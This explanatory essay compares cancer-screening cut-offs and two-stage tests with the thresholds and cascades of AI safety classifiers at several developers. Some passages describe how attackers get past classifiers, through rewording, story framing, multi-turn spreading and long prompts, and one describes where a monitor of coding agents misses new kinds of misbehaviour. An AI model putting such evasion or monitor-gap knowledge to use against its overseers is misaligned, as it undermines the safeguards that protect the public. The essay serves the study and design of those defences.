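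Toes-Zoutendijk and colleagues deny that capacity was the only reason for the decision. They argue that the original cut-off did not give the balance of benefit and harm that the Dutch Health Council had recommended. Kooyker, Toes-Zoutendijk and colleagues (2020), in *The second round of the Dutch colorectal cancer screening program*, say more bluntly that the cut-off went up because referrals exceeded capacity. Both accounts can be true, but they would lead to different decisions later. If capacity was the reason, the cut-off should come down again once there are more colonoscopists.

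Results from the first half of the year also show what the programme lost by raising the cut-off, because it had followed up everyone with a result above 15. With a cut-off of 47, 6,433 fewer people would have tested positive, and the programme would have missed 132 of the 911 cancers it found and 1,351 of the 4,319 advanced adenomas. As expected, positive tests between the two cut-offs had a lower yield, but about 23% of them still led to one of these findings, compared with 40% of those above 47.

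Many of the people missed were screened again. Kooyker and colleagues compared people who had faced a cut-off of 15 and then 47 two years later with people who had faced 47 both times. Over the two rounds, the programme found cancer or an advanced adenoma in 52.6 per 1,000 of the first group and 45.6 per 1,000 of the second. For cancer alone, the figures were 7.5 and 6.9, a difference that could be due to chance. Repeat screening makes a high cut-off less harmful because most bowel growths develop slowly. A company can't use a later check to stop a dangerous answer that has already reached an attacker.

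The pilots failed to predict the positivity rate partly because the programme had bought a different brand of test from the one they used. Toes-Zoutendijk and colleagues also suspect that manufacturers had changed the fluid in the collection tube. The same threshold of 15 therefore gave different operating points on different tests. AI companies face the same problem because they often retrain their classifiers, and a score of 0.7 from the new version may not mean what it meant in the old one.

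### England's move from 120 to 80

England has moved in the opposite direction and began lowering its cut-off from 120 µg/g to 80 in February 2026. It plans to finish by March 2028, according to NHS England's *NHS to detect and prevent thousands more bowel cancers* (2026). NHS England expects to offer 35% more screening colonoscopies each year and to find about 600 more cancers early. About 3 in 100 people who take the test will need further investigation, up from 2 in 100.

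The UK National Screening Committee's *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented* (2026) says that the phased rollout gives screening centres time to recruit staff. The committee recommended a more sensitive test in 2018 and, according to Cancer Research UK, considers 20 the best cut-off. Its advice is based on health gained and money spent, so 20 is roughly the cut-off the cost rule gives, while 80 is what the health service can manage for now. NIHR Evidence's *New pathways could improve bowel screening programme* reports that a cut-off of 120 probably misses 51% of bowel cancers, while a cut-off of 20 would find 82% but send 7.8% of people for a colonoscopy.

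Whyte and Sun (2025), in *Model Health and Resource Consequences of Reducing the Faecal Immunochemical Test*, estimated the yearly effects of each cut-off in England. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows how many more people are examined for each extra cancer found, compared with the row above.

| Cut-off (µg/g) | Positive tests | People examined | Cancers found | Extra people examined per extra cancer |
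|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 102,551 | 78,522 | 6,292 | – |
| 80 | 139,566 | 106,863 | 6,955 | 43 |
| 40 | 232,652 | 178,138 | 10,763 | 19 |
| 20 | 393,667 | 301,425 | 12,088 | 93 |

At a cut-off of 120, the programme examines about 12 people for each cancer it finds. Lowering the cut-off to 80 requires 43 more examinations for each extra cancer found, more than three times as many, but it should also find about 2,000 more high-risk polyps. Whyte and Sun expect cases of bleeding and perforation of the bowel to rise from 133 to 182 a year.

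The figure of 19 for the next step is suspicious, because people with less blood in their stool should be less likely to have cancer. It comes from a pilot study with only 73 cancers, 21 of which had readings between 40 and 60, so a few more or fewer cases in that range would change the figure considerably. England's screening programme can't check it against routine data, because it doesn't examine people below its cut-off. Similarly, an AI company that reviews only flagged exchanges can't know what a lower threshold would catch.

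The cost rule can also account for limited capacity. When colonoscopies are scarce, using one for a borderline screening result makes a patient with symptoms wait longer, which raises C. Whyte and Sun suggest judging each use of colonoscopy by the net benefit per extra procedure, which would put screening and symptomatic patients on the same scale. A company could judge each use of its expert reviewers' time the same way. Companies can usually add computing power faster than a health service can train colonoscopists, so limited capacity is a weaker justification for a high threshold when the next stage is another model.

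### Claude Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with its classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry set to a very low threshold. When a classifier fired, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. At launch, Anthropic said that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests.

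Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this approach a "safety margin". The company sets its classifiers to fire on some requests it knows are probably benign, so a request has to look clearly safe to get through. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch. This fits the cost rule, since a large B justifies acting on a small probability of harm, and C is lower because a fallback inconveniences the user less than a refusal.

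To estimate roughly how large B has to be, suppose that 5% of sessions trigger a fallback, that 1 session in 10,000 is a serious attempt at misuse, and that the classifiers catch every such attempt. One fallback in 500 would then be correct, so the policy is worthwhile on average only if stopping a serious attempt does at least about 500 times as much good as a needless fallback does harm. That ratio seems easy to reach when the attempt seeks help with a major cyberattack or a biological weapon. Flags at the edge of the margin are less likely to be correct, so they are worthwhile only at a higher ratio.

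The margin also protects against attackers who reword a request until its score falls, which the cost rule doesn't account for because it takes scores as given. With a wide margin, a small drop in score gives the attacker access only to material that is probably harmless. Anthropic says the jailbreaks people had reported by the end of June were of this minor kind.

One of those reports led Anthropic to tighten its safeguards further. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and the US government responded with export controls that took the model offline for more than two weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

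### Moving the threshold or improving the test

On August 7, Anthropic relaxed the biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company had deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch. The company then rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

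A higher threshold alone could produce a fall of that size. Moving the made-up classifier's threshold from 30 to 80 would cut its flags by more than 90%. Anthropic says the new version is better at telling benign queries from dual-use ones, which have both beneficial and harmful uses, and that it still "generally" flags harmful and dual-use research. That suggests the classifier improved, but Anthropic doesn't report its sensitivity before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% fall came from a better classifier.

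The update also changed what counts as a case. The new rules describe in detail which benign uses are exempt, including questions about lab results and symptoms, so some exchanges that the old classifier correctly flagged under the old rules are now out of scope. In screening, this is closer to redefining the disease than to moving the cut-off or using a better test. To separate the effects of these three kinds of change, Anthropic would need to run both classifiers on the same exchanges, labelled under one set of rules, and compare their misses at the same false-positive rate.

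### Different thresholds for different people

Bowel cancer testing uses different cut-offs for different groups. English guidance recommends urgent referral for people with symptoms whose FIT result is at least 10 µg/g, an eighth of the new screening cut-off. A colonoscopy carries much the same risk for both groups, but cancer is more common among people with symptoms, so less blood is enough to justify one.

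The WISDOM trial tested the broader idea that screening should depend on risk. It randomly assigned about 28,000 American women aged 40 to 74 to annual mammograms or to a schedule based on their genes, breast density, family history and other risk factors. Women at the highest risk had a mammogram and an MRI every year, while those at average risk had a mammogram every two years. Low-risk women in their forties had no mammograms until they turned 50 or their risk rose. The results, published in *JAMA* in December 2025, showed that risk-based screening was no worse than annual screening at preventing advanced cancers, although it didn't reduce the number of biopsies. WISDOM varied how and how often women were tested but not the cut-off for calling them back, so it supports matching effort to risk more than it supports any particular set of thresholds.

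For a safety classifier, the odds form from the previous section shows how much the threshold should move. If B stays at 500 times C and 1 in 1,000 exchanges from ordinary accounts is harmful, the best of the four thresholds for those accounts is 60. It falls to 30 for accounts with worrying histories if 1 in 100 of their exchanges is harmful, and rises to 80 for vetted professionals if 1 in 5,000 of theirs is. The company acts at the same probability of harm in every case, but that probability corresponds to a different score for each group.

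As part of its stricter policy for higher-risk accounts, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse them a wider range of requests that could serve good or bad ends. It also applies stricter limits on some topics to users it believes are under 18. That rule has a different basis, because the same answer may do a teenager more harm, which changes B as well as the base rate.

Some developers give vetted users more access. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities first, and then to extend it to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, to selected security organisations. The case for a higher threshold is stronger for these users because vetting lowers the base rate, and because they lose more when a classifier interrupts them,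 which makes C higher.

An attacker can get around tiers like these by opening a new account to lose a bad history, or by stealing the login of a vetted user, who faces the fewest checks. And if a company judges risk by earlier flags, false alarms can lead to more false alarms. A virology student whose coursework sets off the classifier would move to a lower threshold, which would set it off more often and make the account look even riskier. Evidence from outside the classifier, such as an identity check or a review by a person, would break that loop.

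### When a single miss could be catastrophic

A biological attack could kill millions of people. If B is that large, C ÷ (B + C) is practically zero, and the rule seems to imply that the company should block everything. For the made-up classifier, this happens once B is about 7,000 times C. The rule may therefore seem useless for the cases that matter most.

The first reply is that B is the harm the block prevents, which is usually much less than the full harm of an attack. Suppose an attack would do a billion times as much harm as one needless interruption (C). If an answer raises an attacker's chance of success by 1 in 10,000, the expected harm from that answer is 100,000 times C. If the attacker can get the same help elsewhere, the answer adds almost no expected harm. Anthropic made this argument about the Amazon report, saying that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities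 and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one working demonstration of an attack.

Other safeguards reduce B further. The model may refuse on its own, and later monitoring may lead to a ban before the attacker has enough to act on. If those layers would stop nine in ten of the attacks that this classifier misses, B in the example drops to 10,000 times C. That figure holds only if the layers fail independently. A jailbreak that gets past the classifier may well get past the model too, and then B would barely drop.

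C can also be much larger than a moment's annoyance. Anthropic says AI's greatest opportunity to do good is in biology and medicine, and that Fable 5 wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development even after the August update. Blocking a defender's request can leave a security hole open for the next attacker. If the average blocked request were worth ten times as much as assumed so far, B would be only 1,000 times C, and the best threshold for the made-up classifier would be 50.

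All of these inputs are invented, and the result is very sensitive to them. If an answer raised the attacker's chance of success by 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000, B would be 100,000 times C even after the other two adjustments, and blocking everything would again be the best choice. Anthropic assessed that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help with biology that they couldn't find anywhere else. On that assessment, the objection is right about biology, and Anthropic accordingly blocked almost every biology query at launch.

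But blocking almost all biology affected only a small part of what people used Fable 5 for. A request for a soup recipe is far less likely to lead to an attack than the 1 in 1,000 that the example assumes for every exchange, so it can pass even when B is enormous. Safely letting more people through within biology requires either a classifier that can clear harmless questions with much greater confidence or better knowledge of who is asking. Anthropic's alternative in June was to hold back the whole model while it worked on the classifier, which it estimated would have taken weeks or months.

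## Two-stage designs: screen everyone, then confirm

A classifier that clears harmless questions with more confidence usually needs more computing power. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes one such model, which reasons through a written policy before giving a verdict, and lists the time and computing power it needs as a limitation. Biopsies and colonoscopies also take more time and resources than simpler tests, so medicine and AI safety both often reserve the better test for cases that a simpler one has flagged.

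### Multiplying the two stages

At a threshold of 30, the made-up classifier flags 90% of harmful exchanges and 30% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 exchanges, 100 of them harmful, it sends 90 harmful and 29,970 harmless ones to a larger model. If the larger model flags 90% of the harmful exchanges it sees and 1% of the harmless ones, the company acts on 81 harmful exchanges and about 300 harmless ones.

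Because the company acts only if both stages flag an exchange, the rates multiply:

overall sensitivity = sensitivity of stage 1 × sensitivity of stage 2

overall false-positive rate = false-positive rate of stage 1 × false-positive rate of stage 2

Here the overall sensitivity is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and the overall false-positive rate is 0.3 × 0.01, or 0.3%. The likelihood ratios also multiply, so a ratio of 3 followed by a ratio of 90 turns odds of 1 to 999 into 270 to 999, a PPV of 21%. With a threshold of 50 and no second stage, the small classifier would catch almost as many harmful exchanges (80) but raise 9,990 false alarms.

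The larger model's two rates have to be conditional on the small classifier having flagged the exchange. A harmless exchange that scores above 30 probably touches on a sensitive subject, so it is harder to clear than an exchange about a recipe. If the company tests the larger model on ordinary traffic instead, it will probably measure a false-positive rate that is too low for this calculation.

Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, derive the same formulas for automated judges that decide whether an attack on an AI model has worked. In their example, adding a second judge raises the PPV from 14% to 57% but lowers overall sensitivity from 90% to about 77%.

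The second stage can correct the first stage's false alarms but not its misses. The small classifier lets 10 of the 100 harmful exchanges through without passing them to the larger model, so even a perfect second stage could catch only the other 90.

### When both stages make the same mistakes

If the larger model's 90% and 1% are its rates over all traffic, the result depends on whether it makes errors on the same exchanges as the small classifier.

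| | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | PPV | Exchanges the larger model reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages, unrelated errors | 81 | 300 | 21% | 30,060 |
| Two stages, complete overlap | 90 | 999 | 8% | 30,060 |
| Larger model alone | 90 | 999 | 8% | 100,000 |

With complete overlap, the small classifier has already flagged every harmless exchange that the larger model wrongly flags, so it removes none of the final false alarms. Both also miss the same ten harmful exchanges, so the second stage doesn't reduce sensitivity further. The two-stage design gives the same verdicts as the larger model alone but requires only 30% of the reading.

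The benefit of a second stage therefore depends on what the company would do without it. If the company would act on the cheap classifier's flags, adding a second stage greatly reduces false alarms. If it could afford to run the larger model on everything, a two-stage design mainly saves money, and it reduces false alarms only to the extent that the two stages make different mistakes.

Noumi and colleagues consider a worse case, in which the second judge repeats some of the first judge's mistakes. The gain shrinks as their errors become more correlated and vanishes when the correlation is complete. They warn that correlated errors are likely when both judges are the same model with different prompts, and recommend that the second judge use a different provider's model, a different kind of evidence or a rule-based check. Their figures come from assumed rather than measured error rates, but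 the advice follows from the arithmetic.

### What each threshold is for

The first threshold should be low enough to send nearly every harmful exchange to the second stage, and that stage's capacity is the main limit on how low it can be. The last threshold determines whom the company refuses or bans, so it is the one that should control false alarms and follow the cost rule.

Judging the whole system by its PPV can lead a company to set the first threshold too high. If the company raised it from 30 to 80 and the larger model's conditional rates stayed the same, the larger model would read only 2,548 exchanges and the final PPV would rise from 21% to 64%. But the system would catch just 45 of the 100 harmful exchanges.

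OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives an example of how a high first cut-off can miss cases. OpenAI uses a monitor to check its own coding agents for misbehaviour. The monitor rates severity from 0 to 4, and people mainly review cases rated 3 or 4. On 21 real transcripts that staff had rated 3, the monitor gave at least a 3 in 97.6% of repeated runs.

To test how well the monitor would catch kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had described to it, OpenAI removed the description of each known kind from the monitor's instructions and ran it again. The monitor still rated 95% of the severity-3 cases at 2 or above, but fewer than half at 3 or above. With a cut-off of 3, most cases of a new kind would never reach a reviewer. A cut-off of 2 would catch nearly all of them, but reviewers would have more transcripts to read. OpenAI is developing extra stages to pick out the unusual cases among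 those rated 1 or 2.

### A second scan for uncertain lung nodules

Two large trials of lung cancer screening show how much a second test can do. The National Lung Screening Trial (NLST) in the United States randomly assigned 53,454 current and former heavy smokers to three annual low-dose CT scans or three annual chest X-rays. CT screening reduced deaths from lung cancer by 20%, according to the results published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2011. A scan counted as positive if it showed a nodule, or small lump, at least 4 mm across that wasn't clearly benign. About 24% of the CT scans were positive, and 96.4% of those positives were false.

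The NELSON trial in the Netherlands and Belgium measured each nodule's volume and used two cut-offs. Nodules under 50 cubic millimetres counted as negative, and those over 500 went to a lung specialist. People with a nodule in between had another scan about three months later, and the trial referred them only if the nodule was growing fast enough to double in volume within 400 days.

In NELSON's first round, 7,557 people had a scan. The first scan was positive for 119 of them and uncertain for 1,451.

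| First round of NELSON | People referred | Lung cancers found | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| If everyone with an uncertain scan had been referred | 1,570 | about 70 | about 4.5% |
| With the repeat scan | 196 | 70 | 36% |

In NELSON, the repeat scan prevented more than 90% of the false alarms, and the first round's sensitivity was still about 95%. After ten years, lung cancer deaths among men were 24% lower with screening than without it. The PPV in NLST's first round was 3.8%, although both trials found cancer in about 1% of the people they scanned. The trials differed in other ways too, so the comparison within NELSON is stronger evidence for the repeat scan than the comparison with NLST.

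The second scan worked well because it provided new evidence. A single image can't show whether a nodule is growing, so another radiologist rereading the first scan would probably have been unsure about many of the same nodules. NELSON could also wait three months for the second scan, but a safety classifier has seconds at most, although it gains some new evidence as the model writes more of its answer.

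### MRI between the blood test and the biopsy

Prostate screening usually starts with a blood test for PSA, a protein that the prostate makes. Doctors used to follow a high result with a systematic biopsy, taking samples from all over the prostate. Many programmes now do an MRI scan first.

The British PROMIS study, published in *The Lancet* in 2017, measured how accurate MRI is at this stage. In the study, 576 men with suspected prostate cancer had an MRI and then a very thorough biopsy, whatever the MRI showed. MRI had a sensitivity of 93% for clinically significant cancer (cancer likely to need treatment) and a specificity of 41%. Because most of the men already had a high PSA, these are the kind of conditional rates used in the series formulas. A positive MRI has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6, but if only men with a positive MRI had a biopsy, about four in ten men without significant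 cancer would still avoid one.

GÖTEBORG-2, a Swedish trial, tested the whole sequence in screening with 17,980 men aged 50 to 60. Everyone with a PSA of at least 3 nanograms per millilitre had an MRI. In the reference group, all of these men also had a systematic biopsy, with extra samples from anything suspicious on the MRI. In the other group, only men with a suspicious MRI had a biopsy, and doctors sampled only the suspicious areas.

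| Per 1,000 men screened | Biopsy for every high PSA | Biopsy only after a suspicious MRI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinically significant cancers | 11.3 | 9.2 |
| Clinically insignificant cancers | 12.0 | 5.5 |

Requiring a suspicious MRI halved the number of insignificant cancers found, most of which would never have caused harm. The difference in significant cancers could be due to chance, but the formulas predict some loss. In the reference group, 10 of the 68 men with significant cancer were diagnosed only through the systematic biopsy, so the MRI-first approach would have missed them at that visit. Their cancers were mostly small, and most of these men were monitored regularly instead of being treated immediately. A later PSA test would give doctors another chance to find such cancers.

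### An AI score that decides how many radiologists look

The Swedish MASAI trial used AI software as a cheap first stage, but a radiologist still read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard mammography screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

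| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| PPV of a recall | 30.5% | 25.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, with no loss of specificity. Finding more cancers doesn't by itself show a benefit, because the extra ones could have been harmless. The trial therefore also compared interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Those results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, showed that the AI group did no worse, but couldn't establish that it did better.

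MASAI shows that a low score can safely reduce checking. If the AI gave a cancer a low score, one radiologist still had a chance to find it, so the AI's sensitivity didn't limit the whole programme's. The trial doesn't show that assigning radiologists by score improves detection by itself. Radiologists in the AI group also saw the software's scores and its marks on suspicious areas, which probably explains much of the increase in detection. AI companies could copy MASAI's design by having a medium-sized model read every exchange and saving the largest model for the riskiest ones, but that would cost far more than letting a probe clear most traffic.

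### Anthropic's probe and second classifier

Cunningham and colleagues describe a January 2026 design in which a probe clears most traffic. The probe multiplies the numbers inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 by learned weights and adds up the results. They calculate that, for a typical open model, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of one), while even a small separate language model needs about 8 billion. Exchanges that score above the probe's threshold go to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

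Anthropic tested the system in a shadow deployment in December 2025, running it on real traffic and recording its verdicts without refusing anyone. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Per million exchanges, that is about 55,000 escalations and 500 flags that would have been refusals in a live system.

If 10 of the million exchanges were harmful and the system caught them all, 1 in 5,500 escalations and 1 in 50 refusals would have been correct. The second stage clears 99% of what it receives. The figure of 10 is invented, however, and a shadow deployment can't show how many harmful exchanges the probe missed.

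The cost saving follows from a simple formula in a paper on a small cybersecurity model by Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CTO*. Compared with running the second stage on everything:

relative cost = share escalated + (cost of stage 1 ÷ cost of stage 2)

Anthropic's previous two-stage system had a language model as its first stage. That model needed about a third as much compute as the second stage and escalated about 10% of traffic, so the system used about 0.43 (0.33 + 0.10) times the compute of running the second stage on all traffic. The probe needs almost no compute and escalates 5.5%, which lowers the total to about 0.055. This reduction of about eightfold matches the figure Cunningham and colleagues report.

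The effect on refusals is less impressive.

| System | Computing cost (oldest system = 100) | Refusals on real traffic | Serious vulnerabilities found by testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for all exchanges | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two stages, language model first | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
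| Two stages, probe first | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

Moving from one classifier to two stages cut compute by more than four-fifths but barely changed the refusal rate. If the two stages' errors had been unrelated, a first stage that passed on only 10% of traffic should have removed about nine-tenths of the false alarms. Most likely, both stages flagged the same harmless exchanges. The comparison is rough because Anthropic built the classifiers in those two rows from different versions of Haiku, but the result looks much more like the complete overlap in the made-up example than like unrelated errors.

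The probe version refuses slightly more often than the earlier two-stage system. Most of the drop from the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its original classifiers in 2025 came before the probe was added, though Cunningham and colleagues emphasise the total drop.

It is also too early to say that the probe made the system harder to attack. In 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that got usefully detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions. At the previous system's rate, they would have expected to find one or two, so this result does not show an improvement. Anthropic's separate tests on about 7,000 stored attack exchanges are better evidence. At the same refusal rate on harmless conversations, the probe and the Haiku classifier together let through fewer attacks than either did alone.

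### Why Anthropic averages the two scores

In a strict series design, the second stage has the final say over everything it sees. Anthropic's system instead combines both scores for each escalated exchange:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The scores are log-odds, so zero means harm is as likely as not, and higher scores mean harm is more likely. Suppose the company refuses any exchange with a final score above zero. If the probe gives an exchange +3 and the classifier gives it −1, the final score is 1.2 and the system refuses it, even though the classifier alone would have allowed it. If the probe gives +0.5 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is about −1.1 and the system sends the answer.

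Averaging helps because one score's random errors can cancel the other's. If both scores have errors of typical size σ and the correlation between those errors is r, the error of a simple average has a typical size of:

σ × √((1 + r) ÷ 2)

The averaged score's error is 0.71σ if the two scores' errors are uncorrelated and 0.87σ if their correlation is 0.5. With a correlation of 1, averaging achieves nothing. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attack exchanges, the probe's scores were less correlated with the Haiku classifier's than two separate language-model classifiers' scores were with each other. Pairing the probe with the Haiku classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing the two language models, even though the probe uses far less compute. The probe uses the protected model's internal state, while the other classifiers use the text, so it adds partly different evidence, much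 like the repeat scan in NELSON.

They measured this correlation only on attacks. The refusal rates above suggest that classifiers can still flag the same harmless exchanges too often. The probe alone also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the language models did, so the averaging may help chemistry students less than it hinders attackers.

### Pausing an answer to check it

OpenAI uses two-stage checks in two places for GPT-6 Astra. One pauses an answer in some higher-risk uses, then blocks or resumes it. The classifiers that trigger the pause monitor the model's internal activations while it writes. A false alarm at the first stage only makes the user wait briefly, which justifies a low threshold. OpenAI has to train and tune these classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ.

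These classifiers first appeared with the previous generation of models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity safeguards of its flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. Users could retry a blocked prompt on a weaker model, which makes a wrong block less disruptive, much as Fable 5's fallback does. We can infer little about sensitivity from the tenfold increase, because "potentially harmful" activity includes legitimate work that the safeguards blocked by mistake.

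The other system covers all conversations. Its first stage consists of several topic classifiers, and a conversation goes to the safety reasoner if any of them flags it. Under this rule, miss rates multiply and false alarm rates roughly add, the reverse of what happens in series. If two topic classifiers each missed 4% of relevant conversations and their misses were unrelated, together they would miss only 0.16%. A false alarm at this stage only means that the reasoner has another conversation to check.

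OpenAI published the accuracy of an earlier version of both stages in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025).

| | Topic classifier | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What it looks for | Anything related to biology | Biology content that could help someone do harm |
| Test set | Imitation of ordinary traffic | Deliberately hard cases |
| Sensitivity | 96.0% | 83.8% |
| PPV on the test set | 73.7% | 64.7% |

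A first threshold should favour sensitivity, and OpenAI chose the topic classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology content. The share of harmful biology content that the whole system catches can't be found by multiplying the topic classifier's sensitivity (96.0%) by the monitor's (83.8%), which would give 80%. The topic classifier's figure covers all biology, including homework, and detailed weapons questions may be easier to recognise as biology unless an attacker disguises them. The monitor's test set included jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version, so its sensitivity on more typical harmful requests is probably higher than 83.8%.

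The model's own refusals add another layer, and again a harmful answer gets out only if every layer misses it. In 2025, the model alone responded safely to 87.9% of difficult prompts from testers with doctorates in relevant subjects. If the monitor missed 16.2% of the remaining 12.1%, and its misses were unrelated to the model's, about 2% of all the prompts would get through both.

The assumption that the misses are unrelated is doubtful. For Astra, OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make their errors less correlated. But in 2025 it used the same list of biological threats to train the model and to build the monitor. If the list omitted a threat, both layers would probably miss it.

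### Sending on only the uncertain cases

All of these systems send anything above the first threshold to a second check. The two-threshold version that Kramár and colleagues tested at Google DeepMind skips that check for the highest scores, just as NELSON referred people with the largest nodules without a repeat scan.

Pauker and Kassirer worked out the theory for doctors in 1980, five years after their paper on the treatment threshold. A test is worth doing only if its result might change the decision. Let r be the cost of reviewing one exchange, and let s and f be the reviewer's sensitivity and false-positive rate. B is still the gain from stopping a harmful exchange and C the cost of stopping a harmless one. If the probability of harm is p, reviewing is better than letting the exchange through when:

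p > (fC + r) ÷ (sB + fC)

Reviewing is better than blocking immediately when:

p < ((1 − f)C − r) ÷ ((1 − f)C + (1 − s)B)

Suppose B is 500 times C, a review costs a hundredth of C, and the reviewer catches 90% of harmful exchanges while wrongly flagging 5% of harmless ones. The company should then review exchanges whose probability of harm is between about 1 in 7,500 and 1 in 54. Above 1 in 54, the damage from harmful exchanges the reviewer misses outweighs the benefit of allowing the harmless ones it clears, so the company should block without review. If the reviewer missed only 1% of harmful exchanges, the upper limit would rise to about 1 in 6.

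To detect requests for help with cyberattacks, Kramár and colleagues combined a probe on Gemini 2.5 Flash with a separate prompt that asked Flash to classify the request. The probe and the prompted classifier had different strengths.

| | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Missed: attacks using published jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed: attacks hidden in very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
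| Missed: attacks spread over a conversation | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed: attacks rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Wrongly flagged: harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Wrongly flagged: ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |

Sending Flash, a language model, the 8% of requests about which the probe was least certain gave a lower overall error than using either alone. Beyond a certain point, sending Flash more requests made the results worse, because overruling the probe where it was confident added more errors than it corrected. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the evidence that the combination performs about as well as Flash while sending it few requests is stronger than the evidence that it performs better. The study covered only users' requests, not the model's answers.

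"Overall error" here depends on how much weight false alarms and missed attacks each get. When Kramár and colleagues set the probe's threshold, they gave the false-positive rate on ordinary requests ten times the weight of the miss rate on attacks. Each rate is calculated within its own group, and attacks are rare, so one missed attack can still count for more than one false alarm. If 1 request in 1,000 is an attack, those weights treat a missed attack as about 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

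### When a second stage adds little

Mayoral-Vilches tested a two-stage design that uses the same model, alias3-micro, for both stages. The model has a fast mode that produces a score without writing anything and a slow mode that writes out its verdict. The test used 300 disguised harmful requests and 210 harmless ones that resembled them. The two-stage version sent requests that scored between 0.3 and 0.7, about a quarter of the total, to the slow mode.

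| | Harmful requests detected (of 300) | Harmless requests flagged (of 210) | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast mode alone | 264 | 13 | 88.0% | 6.2% |
| Slow mode alone | 289 | 30 | 96.3% | 14.3% |
| Two stages | 279 | 32 | 93.0% | 15.2% |

The two-stage version was slightly worse than the slow mode on both measures, and its only advantage was a lower cost. Compared with the fast mode, it caught 15 more harmful requests but raised 19 more false alarms.

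A badly placed threshold caused part of the trouble. Outside the middle band, the system counted any score above 0.2 as harmful, so it flagged a request scoring 0.25 without review but reviewed a more suspicious one scoring 0.5. About 20 of the 210 harmless requests scored between 0.2 and 0.3, and these probably made up most of the 32 false alarms. Letting every request in that range through would have avoided those false alarms but missed roughly 20 more harmful requests, leaving the system about as accurate as the fast mode alone.

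Mayoral-Vilches found that combining the fast and slow modes helped most when they were about equally good and made different mistakes. Combining them raised accuracy over the better mode by 4.9 percentage points in extracting facts about software vulnerabilities and by 1.4 points in reviewing code. The fast mode was far better at detecting whether a model had refused a request, and sending its uncertain cases to the slow mode lowered accuracy by 14.2 points.

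With only 210 harmless requests, the two-stage version's actual false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 21%. Even 11% would be far too high for a classifier that refuses ordinary users. The two-stage version and the slow mode differed by two false alarms, which could easily be chance.

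## Overdiagnosis and the harm done by acting on a flag

A second stage that never made a mistake would still leave some harm, because acting on a correct flag can hurt people. Some cancers grow so slowly that the person dies of something else without noticing them. When screening finds one, the pathologist is right to call it cancer, but the patient gains nothing from the diagnosis and may have an operation because of it. Doctors call this overdiagnosis. *Thyroid fine-needle aspiration biopsy positively correlates with increased diagnosis of thyroid cancer* defines it as diagnosing a condition that would otherwise cause neither symptoms nor death.

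Overdiagnosis is easy to confuse with other kinds of error.

| Problem | Cancer screening | Safety classifier |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | The scan looks suspicious, but the biopsy finds no cancer | The classifier flags a question that the policy allows |
| Misdiagnosis | The pathologist mistakes harmless cells for cancer | A reviewer misreads the policy and confirms a wrong flag |
| Overdiagnosis | The cancer is real but would never have caused harm | The exchange breaks the policy but would never have contributed to harm |
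| Overtreatment | The patient gets more treatment than the cancer requires | The company bans an account when a refusal would have been enough |

Overdiagnosis often leads to overtreatment, but each can happen without the other. A man with a harmless prostate cancer avoids most overtreatment if he only has regular blood tests. A woman whose tumour is dangerous may still have a bigger operation than she needed.

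### Why PPV can't reveal it

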